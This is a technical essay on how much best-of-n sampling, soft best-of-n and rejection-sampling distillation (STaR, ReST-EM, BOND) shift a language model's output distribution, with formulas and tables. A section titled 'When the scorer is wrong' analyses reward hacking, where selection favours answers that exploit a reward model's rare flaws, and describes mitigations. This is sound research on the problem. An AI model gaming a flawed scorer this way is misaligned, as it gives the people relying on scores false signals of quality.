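In the simulation with 1,000 loci, the two approaches nearly agree. An average organism has about 673 favourable variants, and about 2⁻⁹² of all possible genotypes have at least that many. This gives about 92 bits, compared with the 88 bits that Hledík and colleagues measured.

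A population's KL divergence from neutral evolution can be large even when the population is badly adapted, because it measures any departure from the neutral distribution. Reproductive information is large only for organisms that are fitter than most alternatives. But it depends only on the organism's rank, so an equally fit organism that arose by chance would have the same value.

Counting the positions where a mutation would be harmful can give a very different answer from either measure. Such positions make up at least 7% of the human genome, or 49 megabytes at two bits each. In the NK model example that Peck and Waxman use to argue against this method, the genome stops evolving once it is fitter than its 15 million nearest neighbours. The neighbours' fitness values are effectively random, so being fitter than all of them typically puts the genome in about the top ten-millionth of all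 types. Its reproductive information is then around 24 bits, whereas counting positions gives 10 million bits.

Calculating reproductive information exactly would require ranking the fitness of every possible type, which is impractical for whole genomes. Peck and Waxman suggest classifying organisms by observable traits instead. This would leave fewer types to rank and also let biologists apply the measure to groups such as insect colonies.

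## Best-of-n sampling: the exact gain and its shortfall

A short calculation gives the exact shift that best-of-n sampling produces in the distribution of outputs. In wild populations, biologists can usually only estimate the shift from selection because they rarely know the fitness of every genotype. The best-of-n shift is below the upper bound of log2(n) bits by up to 1.44 bits when no two outputs tie, and by much more when many do.

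### The formula when no two outputs tie

An output's quantile, u, is the share of the base distribution that scores below it. An output with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of what the model would write for the same prompt. If scores never tie, the quantile of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 on that interval.

The winner's quantile is below u only if all n draws are below u, which has probability uⁿ. The slope of uⁿ is the density of the winner's quantile, n·u^(n−1). This is also the ratio new(x)/old(x) for an output with quantile u. The KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm among winners, for whom ln u averages −1/n:

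D = ln n + (n−1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n−1)/n nats.

| Outputs drawn, n | Ceiling, log2(n) | Actual shift | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 bit | 0.28 bits | 28% |
| 4 | 2.00 bits | 0.92 bits | 46% |
| 16 | 4.00 bits | 2.65 bits | 66% |
| 64 | 6.00 bits | 4.58 bits | 76% |
| 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 8.52 bits | 86% |

The shortfall grows with n but never exceeds log2(e), or 1.44 bits.

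### Why the best of two gains so little

Keeping the better of two outputs shifts the distribution by only 0.28 bits, while keeping the top half of a large population shifts it by 1 bit, even though both methods select half of the candidates.

As in the earlier case of two survivors out of sixteen, the loss comes from a cutoff that varies between batches. Selecting the top half of a large population always discards an output at the 30th percentile, but that output wins 30% of its pairs. In a quarter of all pairs, both outputs come from the bottom half, so a quarter of the winners also come from the bottom half.

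The shortfall is smaller for larger batches. Keeping the best two of four and picking one of them at random gives a shift of 0.43 bits, while doing the same with the best 500 of 1,000 gives about 0.96 bits.

The loss in average score is proportionally smaller than the loss in bits. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two outputs averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.80 for the top half. Picking the better of two thus gives 71% of the improvement with 28% of the bits. The best of sixteen averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.97 for the top sixteenth of a large population.

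### When the model repeats itself

The formula assumes that every output has a different score and that no output appears twice in a batch. Beirami and colleagues list six earlier papers, the first from 2020, that treated the formula as exact for language models. In their counterexample, a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability 1/2, and one scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws are the worse one, so it returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the shift approaches 1 bit, while the formula's value keeps rising.

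The formula is still an upper limit because of the data processing inequality. We can give each possible output an interval of quantiles as wide as its probability, with higher-scoring outputs in higher intervals. Drawing an output is then the same as drawing a quantile at random and looking up the output whose interval contains it. Best-of-n draws n quantiles, keeps the highest, and looks up its output. Because processing the quantile this way cannot increase the shift, the output's shift is at most the quantile's, which is the value in the formula.

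The gap depends on how often outputs repeat. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most 2n(n−1) nats times the probability that two independent draws are identical, which equals 4 nats (5.8 bits) for each identical pair expected in the batch. If two long essays have a one-in-a-million chance of being identical, the gap for sixteen essays is below 0.001 bits.

The gap between the formula and the actual shift can be large for short answers. Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma on several prompts, including "What is the capital of France?". When the answer was this predictable, the formula was far too high even at about twenty draws. If a model gives the top-scoring answer 90% of the time, the shift can never exceed log2(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, but the formula gives 2.95 bits for twenty draws.

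The shift can also level off and then rise again. In another of their examples, the best of five possible outputs has a probability of 1/10,000 and the other four are equally likely. With 100 draws, the best output rarely appears, so the winner is nearly always the second best. The shift is then about 2.0 bits, while the formula gives 5.2. The best output begins to win regularly only at around 10,000 draws, and the shift eventually climbs to 13.3 bits.

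Nobody can list all the outputs of a real model, so Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only the winner's probability under the original model, ε. With S = 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ, the chance that an output of this probability appears in the batch at least once, the estimate in nats is

S · ln(S/ε) + (1−S) · [ln n + (n−1) · ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n].

This estimate assumes that the winner is the best possible output and that nothing below it repeats. For the model with two outputs and n = 4, it gives 0.72 bits, compared with a true shift of 0.66 bits and the formula's 0.92 bits.

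The estimate never exceeds the formula, and it followed the true divergence closely in numerical tests by Beirami and colleagues. They conjecture that its average is never below the true value. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. A single estimate can still be far off if a rare high scorer turns up in some batches and not in others.

Researchers often plot a method's improvement against its KL divergence from the original model. Those who used the formula for best-of-n overstated its divergence, so best-of-n's true trade-off was at least as good as their plots showed.

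### Pass-or-fail scores

Different outputs can also tie. A program that checks answers to a mathematics problem gives every correct answer the same score, however differently they are worded. If the winner is picked at random from the top scorers, the gain depends only on the pass rate, q, and the number of draws.

At least one answer passes with probability S = 1 − (1−q)ⁿ, so this is the share of correct answers among the winners. Every correct answer becomes S/q times as likely as before, and every wrong one (1−S)/(1−q) times. The shift is

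D = S · log2(S/q) + (1−S) · log2[(1−S)/(1−q)].

| Outputs drawn, n | Formula without ties | Pass rate 1/2 | Pass rate 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 4 | 0.92 bits | 0.66 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 16 | 2.65 bits | 1.00 bit | 0.39 bits |
| 64 | 4.58 bits | 1.00 bit | 2.16 bits |
| 1,000 | 8.52 bits | 1.00 bit | 6.64 bits |

At a pass rate of 1/2, the shift never exceeds 1 bit, however large n is. Sixteen draws nearly always include a correct answer, so drawing 64 only provides more correct answers to choose from at random. In general, the limit at pass rate q is log2(1/q), the shift of a filter that keeps every correct answer and nothing else.

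With a pass rate of 1/100, small batches fall short for the opposite reason. A batch of 16 draws contains no correct answer 85% of the time, and the program then returns a random wrong answer.

The estimate based on the winner's probability fails here because each wording of a correct answer may be extremely improbable. The estimate would then be close to the formula without ties, although the true shift is at most log2(1/q). A tie-breaking rule can raise the shift above this limit. For example, choosing the shortest correct answer adds a second round of selection, but the extra bits make the answer shorter, not more correct.

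### Win rate for a given number of bits

A common measure of improvement is the win rate, the probability that a method's output scores higher than a fresh output from the original model, with a tie counting as half a win. Comparing best-of-n with a fresh output takes n + 1 draws from the original model. Without ties, each draw is equally likely to score highest, so the fresh output wins with probability 1/(n+1) and the win rate of best-of-n is n/(n+1).

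Beirami and colleagues prove that this value is also only an upper limit when ties are possible. With a pass rate of 1/2, the win rate approaches 75%, because half of the fresh outputs also pass and tie with the winner.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out the highest win rate that any method can reach for a given KL divergence, assuming that scores never tie. The win rate is the average quantile of the method's outputs. The best distribution multiplies the probability of an output with quantile u by e^(cu) and then rescales, where a larger c means a larger shift. With this distribution, the highest possible win rate is

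1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c.

| n | Shift | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible for the same shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 bits | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.92 bits | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 2.65 bits | 94.12% | 94.13% |
| 64 | 4.58 bits | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The two nearly coincide because best-of-n multiplies probabilities by a factor proportional to u^(n−1). Near u = 1, this factor is approximately e^((n−1)(u−1)), which has the optimal form, and when n is large, nearly all winners have u near 1.

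A fixed cutoff reaches the bound but has a lower win rate than best-of-n for the same number of bits. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure that draws outputs until one reaches a set score. If each output has probability w of reaching that score, the procedure takes 1/w draws on average, shifts the distribution by exactly log2(1/w) bits and has a win rate of 1 − w/2. A cutoff that gives the same 2.65 bits as best-of-16 has a win rate of 92.0%.

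For the same average number of draws, the fixed cutoff has a higher win rate than best-of-n but shifts the model more. With w = 1/16, it takes sixteen draws on average and reaches a win rate of 96.9%, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16, with a shift of 4 bits. Best-of-n is therefore better when the model should change as little as possible, and a fixed cutoff is better when computation is the main constraint. Choosing the cutoff requires some idea of how the model's outputs will score on each prompt.

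The number of draws also gives an estimate of how far a fixed cutoff shifts the distribution. If the first success comes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) has an average equal to the KL divergence in nats. A first success on the fourth draw gives an estimate of 1.83 nats, or 2.65 bits.

### Soft best-of-n

Win rate doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. The tilted distribution gives the highest average score for a given KL divergence. Its probabilities are each output's original probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), then rescaled to sum to 1, where r is the output's score and λ, the temperature, sets the strength of selection.

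*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) approximates it by drawing n outputs and picking one at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the output's score and λ is the temperature. At a temperature near zero, the procedure almost always picks the highest scorer, as ordinary best-of-n does. At a very high temperature, it picks almost uniformly, so the output distribution hardly changes.

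The paper gives an example in which ordinary best-of-n does badly. A model has three outputs with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%, which score 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-four raises the average score from 0.086 to 0.239 and shifts the output distribution by 0.61 bits. A tilted distribution with the same shift would average about 0.318. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it makes the middle output much more common even though that output scores far below the best one. The tilted distribution puts more of the added probability on the best output.

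For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence of the tilted distribution from the distribution that soft best-of-n produces is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n nats. At λ = 0.5 and n = 16, this bound is 0.12 bits. At λ = 0.2, a similar bound requires more than 400 draws, because the tilted distribution then depends heavily on rare high scorers that a small batch would miss.

The temperature also limits the shift. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, write β for 1/λ and prove that the shift is at most

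log2[ n / (1 + (n−1) · e^(−β)) ] bits.

An output is most likely to be picked when it scores 1 and all the others score 0, and applying the cap on ratios to that case gives the bound. With β = 1 and sixteen outputs, the bound is 1.30 bits instead of 4. It never exceeds 1.44 bits at this temperature, however many outputs the model writes.

### Choosing part by part

Selection can gain many more bits if it is applied to each part of an output separately. Suppose an answer has ten independent parts and its score is the average of the parts' scores. Choosing the best of four complete answers gives a shift of 0.92 bits. Choosing the best of four versions of each part takes the same amount of generated text, but the ten shifts add up to 9.2 bits.

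The single-round ceiling (here 2 bits) does not apply because, as with recombination, the finished answer can combine parts from different drafts. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses this simplified case to explain why choosing among complete sequences becomes inefficient as they get longer.

The parts of a real text depend on one another, and a program often cannot score a half-finished answer reliably. Beirami and colleagues still report that selecting block by block generally achieves a similar trade-off between score and KL divergence with a tenth as many draws.

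### When the scorer is wrong

These calculations hold whether or not the score measures anything worthwhile. In practice, the scorer is often a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. Best-of-n then selects for a high predicted preference, which is a proxy for quality.

If score and quality are jointly normal, the share of the bits gained in score that carry over to quality is at most the squared correlation between the two, as with heritability in breeding. But a scorer's errors can do much more harm than this suggests if they are concentrated among the highest scores.

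Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, and the scorer ranks all of them above ordinary wrong answers. But one answer in 10,000 is wrong in a way that gets the highest score.

| Outputs drawn, n | Winner is correct | Winner exploits the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 99.2% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

As the number of draws rises from 64 to 10,000, the shift grows from 3.3 to 8.7 bits and accuracy falls from 99% to 37%. The flaw affects so few answers that a test on ordinary outputs would probably miss it. Best-of-n can make these answers up to n times as common, and with enough draws they become most of the answers selected.

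Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimization. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known measurements in 2023, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. According to Aminian and colleagues, improvement grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence when the score is the true measure of quality, but quality can decline as the model moves further from its starting point if the score is only a proxy.

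#### How many draws are too many

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived how the damage depends on the number of draws. They measured the scorer's error, ε, as the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true score on the model's ordinary outputs. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error among winners is at most n·ε², and the average error is at most √n·ε. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, this limit is 0.04 for 16 draws, 0.1 for 100, and 1, the full range of scores, for 10,000.

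Drawing too few outputs is also a problem, because the batch may not contain a good answer. Huang and colleagues express this through coverage, C, which is defined using a target distribution of good answers. For each answer, they divide its probability under the target by its probability under the model, and C is the average of this ratio over answers drawn from the target. If the target consists of all correct answers and the pass rate is 1/4, C is 4. A higher C means the model produces good answers less often.

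Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, best-of-n falls short of the target's average true score by at most

C/n + √n · ε.

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises, so the shortfall is smallest at an intermediate n. This best n is proportional to ε^(−2/3), again ignoring logarithms, and leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can do no better in the worst case, but that other methods can achieve a shortfall proportional to ε. Reducing the scorer's error to a thousandth would reduce the worst-case shortfall about a hundredfold for best-of-n and a thousandfold for the other methods.

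The disadvantage disappears if there is a fixed limit on how many times likelier the target makes any output than the model does. Best-of-n then matches the best possible dependence on ε, provided n is slightly larger than that limit. A target that keeps only the correct answers meets this condition, because it makes each of them 1/q times as likely as the model does.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, Huang and colleagues used a public reward model to choose among answers from several language models. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the predicted scores of the chosen answers stayed high.

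The alternative accepts each output with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. A separate setting limits how much more likely any output can become, so drawing more outputs does not keep increasing the damage from errors. In the experiments, the method's accuracy hardly declined as n grew.

#### Softening the choice

Aminian and colleagues study the same problem for soft best-of-n. They first convert true and proxy scores into quantiles, so that a scorer counts as perfect if it ranks outputs correctly, whatever numbers it assigns. They then define an error that depends on β, the strength of selection:

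(1/β) · ln[ average of e^(β·(true − proxy)²) ].

When β is close to zero, this measure is the ordinary mean squared error. As β grows, it approaches the square of the largest error on any output. Suppose a scorer is wrong by 0.8 on one output in 10,000 and almost exact on the rest. The measure is about 0.00006 for β near zero, 0.006 for β = 10 and 0.64 in the limit of large β, which corresponds to ordinary best-of-n.

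Softer selection therefore reduces the effect of rare, large errors, but it also picks the best answer less often. Ordinary best-of-n is preferable if the scorer is accurate, while an intermediate β can work better if it is not. These results compare upper limits on the loss, so they do not guarantee that softening helps in any particular case.

An experiment in an earlier version of the paper, by Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), is consistent with this analysis. A one-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 answered prompts from a set designed to expose unsafe behaviour. Either a strong or a weak reward model scored the answers for selection, and a separate language model judged the results. With the weak reward model, quality fell when n was large, and softer selection reduced the decline.

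The scorer can also be improved. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several scorers and adjusts their weights, which reduced reward hacking on mathematics problems and questions about images.

#### Keeping a top fraction instead of the single best

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the conclusion that best-of-n is inferior. They measure success by win rate, because people usually judge chatbot answers by comparing two of them, and a numerical true score may not exist. They measure the scorer's error by how often it picks the wrong one of two ordinary outputs. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also note that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly matched or beat the more complicated method, either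 in quality or in the number of draws needed.

The two results are compatible because a rare answer with an enormous true score can dominate an average but hardly affects a win rate. In both analyses, too large an n leads to reward hacking.

Sriraman and Block's remedy is truncation selection, in which the program draws N outputs, keeps the best N/M and returns one of these at random. With M fixed, the shift is at most log2(M) bits for any N, and it approaches this limit as N grows if scores do not tie. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer follows the same rule.

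In the example with the flawed scorer, setting M to 64 limits the answers that exploit the flaw to at most 64 in 10,000 returned. With 10,000 draws, about 99.4% of the returned answers are correct, compared with 37% when the program returns the highest-scoring answer. Someone still has to choose M, and the right value depends on how often the scorer is wrong.

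## Training on the survivors: expert iteration and best-of-n distillation

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, so every new prompt requires another n outputs. Distillation moves this extra computation into training. Developers train the model on the selected outputs until it writes similar ones at the first attempt. The trained model, or student, can then supply the candidates for further rounds of selection and training.

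How far this loop can shift a model depends on how well the student copies the survivors and on the bar outputs must clear. We first assume that copying is perfect, so the student's outputs have exactly the survivors' distribution. Rounds after the first then yield gains only if the bar rises with the model.

### A fixed bar pays once

A pass-or-fail check applies the same standard in every round. In model training, "rejection sampling" usually means keeping the outputs that pass such a check and discarding the rest. On a prompt with pass rate q, this shifts the distribution by exactly log2(1/q) bits.

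At a pass rate of 1/64, the shift is 6 bits, and the model writes 64 outputs on average for each correct one. A student that learns perfectly from the correct outputs then answers that prompt correctly every time. From the second round on, the filter keeps everything, so the selected fraction is 1 and the gain is zero. Drawing 6,400 outputs in the first round instead of 64 gives the student about 100 correct answers to learn from, but the shift is still 6 bits.

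A small batch of outputs often contains no correct answer to such a prompt, so the prompt drops out of the training set. The chance of this is 60% with 32 outputs and 5% with 192.

Later rounds help a student that copies imperfectly. Suppose training raises the pass rate only from 1/64 to 1/8 and doesn't change the relative frequencies within the correct answers or within the wrong ones. The student is then 0.23 bits from the base distribution. The second filter needs an average of only 8 outputs per success and shifts the student's distribution by 3 bits. Repetition makes correct answers easier to find and gives the student another chance to learn them, but the survivors have the same distribution as in the first round, 6 bits from the base.

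### Expert iteration, STaR and ReST-EM

Anthony, Tian and Barber first developed the loop under the name "expert iteration" in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They applied it to Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. The slow "expert" was a program that searched ahead through possible moves, and the fast "apprentice" was a neural network trained to predict the expert's choices. The apprentice then guided the next search. With this guidance, the search won 97% of games against the same search without it. Doubling the number of simulated games in the plain search instead gave a win rate of 56%.

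Anthony and colleagues name two factors that control the speed of learning. The gap between expert and apprentice limits the improvement in each round, and how accurately the new apprentice copies the expert determines how much of that improvement it keeps. The first factor corresponds to the gain from selection and the second to the loss in distillation.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The model wrote a rationale, or step-by-step reasoning, before each answer. The researchers kept the rationales that led to correct answers, retrained the original model on them and repeated the process. The final model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that had been trained to answer directly.

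The loop stalled on problems the model never solved, because they left nothing to train on. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added "rationalization": they showed the model the correct answer, asked for a rationale leading to it, and then trained the model on that rationale as if it had seen no hint. The hint changes the distribution the candidates are drawn from. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts without the hint and half the time with it, the filter contributes 1 bit, while the survivors are at least 9.97 bits from the model's unaided output. But in preliminary tests by Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (*Beyond Human Data*, 2023), rationalization produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

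Singh and colleagues call their version ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between reweighting samples and refitting a model to them. The target in each round is the current model's distribution multiplied by the reward. When the reward is 0 or 1, this multiplication is the clean filter described above.

They used Google's PaLM 2 models to draw 32 solutions for each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection, and kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. The models solved about 5,000 of the problems at least once. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3% accuracy on test problems, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. If the student had copied its training data perfectly, and training on one prompt had not affected the others, the extra rounds would have added nothing. Their small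 advantage suggests that the first student had not learned everything in its data, or that it could solve problems the original model had missed.

### Current use

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used only this kind of training, called rejection sampling, for the first several versions of its chat model trained from human preferences. Later versions added reinforcement learning after it. Meta drew the samples from its largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on them.

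In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) describe rejection sampling as a standard method for training programs that carry out long tasks with tools. It improved their model's success rate by 2.4% on a benchmark of real software repairs. They then kept the failed attempts as well, used a second model to assess each step, and trained only on the steps it rated sound, leaving the others in as context. This raised the improvement to 3.7%. A failed attempt can contain many good steps, which a filter on complete attempts discards.

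Two other recent projects used the method on a large scale. *Marathoner* (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 on 53,000 tasks and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the 40,820 successful attempts. Most of the smaller model's gain may be unrelated to filtering, because the candidates came from a stronger model. The filter's contribution has to be measured against Kimi K3's output, not the smaller model's.

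*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for agents in the physical world, trained with rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. The developers drew four reasoning traces per question, kept about a million that passed several filters, and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. Four draws are enough for moderately hard questions, but at a pass rate of 1/64, a batch of four contains a correct answer only 6% of the time.

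### Reaching beyond the base model

Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches a model anything it could not already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If the base model (the model before this training) solves a problem in 1/64 of its attempts, its expected pass@1 on that problem is 1.6% and its expected pass@256 is 98%. A student that always solves the problem raises both to 100%, so nearly all the improvement appears at small k. If the base model never solves a problem, the filter keeps none of its attempts and both figures stay at zero.

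Measurements largely follow this pattern. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

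Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it differs slightly from training on survivors. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared the two directly by training a 4-billion-parameter model on counting problems with either rejection sampling or GRPO. With GRPO, the average accuracy of a single sample rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. With 64 attempts, the base model solved 98% of the test problems, and no trained version solved more. At 98% there was almost no room to improve, so the experiment is better evidence that training makes rare successes common than that it cannot produce new ones.

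Singh and colleagues, however, found that ReST-EM improved a PaLM 2 model at every number of attempts they tried, although the improvement was typically largest at one attempt.

Training can also reach further when the candidates come from a stronger model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues looked for problems that a model failed to solve, or barely solved, in 256 attempts. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, because each reward equals the group's average. Before each stage of reinforcement learning, they therefore trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to about twenty such problems. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

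*Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) also used training examples from outside the model, but first rewrote them with a sampling procedure to make them more like the model's own output. The trained model solved more problems than the base model, even with many attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues likewise found that distillation from a stronger model widened the range of problems a student model could solve.

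#### Why rare successes are so expensive

Two theoretical papers find that training takes more samples or checks when the base model rarely succeeds. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) analyses training on filtered reasoning traces and finds that the number of samples per prompt has to grow in proportion to a coverage coefficient, which is larger when the base model rarely produces correct traces. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study reinforcement learning in a simplified language model and prove that the number of checks grows roughly as 1/α, where α is the probability that the base model gives the correct response. When the base model does little better than random guessing, this number can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

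Checking each step avoids the exponential growth in the number of attempts. Suppose an answer takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete answer is correct about once in a million attempts. If a program can check every step and keep the first correct version before going on, the model needs only about 40 single-step attempts. Both procedures gain 20 bits through selection, but the second gains them one at a time.

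A model can also learn little from problems that are too easy. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) compares the permitted length of an answer with the average length the model needs to reach its first correct solution. In the paper's experiments, learning was most efficient when the permitted length was 1.5 to 2 times the length needed. Successes were too rare to learn from when the limit was much shorter, and when it was much longer the model already succeeded so often that each round added little, as one would expect when log2(1/q) is close to zero.

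### A moving bar: t rounds of best-of-n

Best-of-n compares outputs with one another, so the score needed to win rises as the model improves. After one round, the winner's quantile under the original model is below u with probability uⁿ. If distillation is perfect, single outputs from the student have this same distribution. The best of n outputs from the student is therefore below u with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, which is u to the power n². After t rounds the exponent is nᵗ, so t rounds of perfectly distilled best-of-n are the same as best-of-nᵗ from the original model.

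For n = 4 and scores without ties, the rounds add up as follows:

| Rounds | Equivalent to | Sum of the ceilings | Total shift | Added by the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 2 bits | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 4 bits | 2.65 bits | 1.73 bits |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 6 bits | 4.58 bits | 1.93 bits |
| 4 | best-of-256 | 8 bits | 6.56 bits | 1.98 bits |
| 5 | best-of-1,024 | 10 bits | 8.56 bits | 2.00 bits |

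Each round shifts the distribution that enters it by the same 0.92 bits, but measured from the original model, later rounds add nearly the full 2 bits. The total is 1.08 bits below the ceiling after one round and never more than 1.44 bits below it, however many rounds follow. Most of the loss from a cutoff that varies between batches therefore occurs in the first round. As rounds accumulate, the bound becomes nearly tight in relative terms, with the total rising from 46% of the ceiling after one round to 86% after five.

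Unlike in a sexual population, the total gain can't exceed the sum of the per-round ceilings. Perfect copying creates no new combinations, so after t rounds no output is more than nᵗ times as likely as it was at the start.

A moving bar also needs a score that still separates good outputs from better ones. With a pass-or-fail check and a pass rate of 1/64, four rounds of best-of-4 raise the share of correct answers to 6%, 22%, 64% and then 98%. The total shift then levels off at 6 bits, the same limit as for a fixed bar.

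#### Twelve samples instead of 64

Three rounds of best-of-4 take 12 samples per prompt and gain 4.58 bits, the same as drawing 64 samples at once. Drawing 12 at once would gain only 2.26 bits. Repeated rounds need fewer samples because each round starts at the level the previous one reached. Six rounds of best-of-2 also take 12 samples and match best-of-64, while four rounds of best-of-3 take 12 and match best-of-81, which is slightly better.

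The comparison leaves out the training runs between rounds. It also assumes that the student can learn what winning outputs have in common from the winners on thousands of other prompts. Without that, twelve samples per prompt would be too few, because each batch of four yields only one winner, and the student would need the winners of many batches to learn how the winners for a single prompt are distributed.

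### BOND

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) built the training method *BOND* (best-of-n distillation) on this composition rule. It aims to bring the student's distribution as close as possible to the best-of-n distribution, so that one sample from the student is as good as the winner of n.

The method measures closeness in both directions. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the student is large when the student rarely writes outputs that often win. Reducing it amounts to ordinary training on the winners, and tends to produce a student that covers all of them but also writes some poor outputs. The divergence of the student from best-of-n is large when the student writes outputs that seldom win. Reducing that one tends to concentrate the student on a few safe outputs. BOND minimizes a weighted average of the two, a form of the Jeffreys divergence:

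(1 − β) · D(best-of-n ‖ student) + β · D(student ‖ best-of-n).

Sessa and colleagues mostly set β to 1/2. Both terms can be finite, because best-of-n can return even the worst output if all n draws happen to be that output. With a clean filter, the second term would be infinite for any student that still produced a rejected type.

The second term requires an estimate of how likely best-of-n is to return a given output. If no two different outputs tie, this probability is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the share of the original model's outputs that score no higher than the given output and G is the share that score strictly lower. The program estimates F and G by comparing the output with samples from the original model.

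Minimizing the second term is a form of reinforcement learning whose reward is essentially the logarithm of the output's quantile. This reward mainly discourages bad outputs, because moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 nats, while moving from the 90th to the 99th adds less than 0.1.

#### Iterating with two samples

Aiming directly for a large n takes a lot of compute, and raising the quantiles to a high power magnifies small errors in them. The practical version, J-BOND, uses n = 2 and a moving "anchor", a second copy of the model that stands in for the original. For each prompt, the student generates one output and the anchor generates two. The better of the anchor's outputs becomes a training example. If the student's output scores below both, it receives a penalty of ln 16. A median output scores below both a quarter of the time, so the penalty lowers its reward by ln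 2 on average, which matches the logarithm of its quantile, ln(1/2) = −ln 2. After each step, the anchor's parameters move a fraction of the way towards the student's (2% in the main experiments).

Sessa and colleagues first tested the iterative method on summaries of news articles. Versions that aimed for a fixed n of 4, 8 or 16 stopped improving, with the smallest n stopping first, while iterative versions with n = 2 or 4 kept improving. Both kinds had essentially the same average score at a given KL divergence from the original model. The composition rule implies this, since many small selections should give the same result as one large one.

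In a test with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND's divergence grew steadily during training, and it scored higher than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, at the same divergence. Its accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems was 54.2%, compared with 45.4% for REINFORCE. It led by 4.6 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and by about one point on MATH. These figures are for the best of several saved versions of each model, so they somewhat overstate the performance of both methods.

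### How well students copy

#### Few examples where there is most to learn

If a prompt's pass rate is q, the number of survivors is proportional to q, but the student has to learn a shift of log2(1/q) bits from the base distribution. With 192 samples per prompt, a pass rate of 3/4 yields 144 correct answers and a shift of 0.42 bits, while a pass rate of 1/64 yields three correct answers and a shift of 6 bits. Most of the training data therefore comes from prompts on which the model has little left to gain.

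Chaudhry's experiment had this problem. Rejection sampling on 100 problems of mixed difficulty kept 7,961 answers, and only 595 came from the hardest third. When the student always chose its most probable next word, it solved 69.6% of new problems, compared with 67.3% for the base model. On the hardest problems, students trained by rejection sampling scored between 23% and 30%, and the base model scored 29%.

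On a subset of 73 problems, one round of rejection sampling gave 66.9% accuracy, three rounds gave 70.1%, and GRPO gave 77.8%. The two extra rounds therefore closed about 30% of the gap between one round and GRPO. That figure is uncertain because testing the same model on a different computer could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of answers per problem, as Singh and colleagues did, might have narrowed the gap further.

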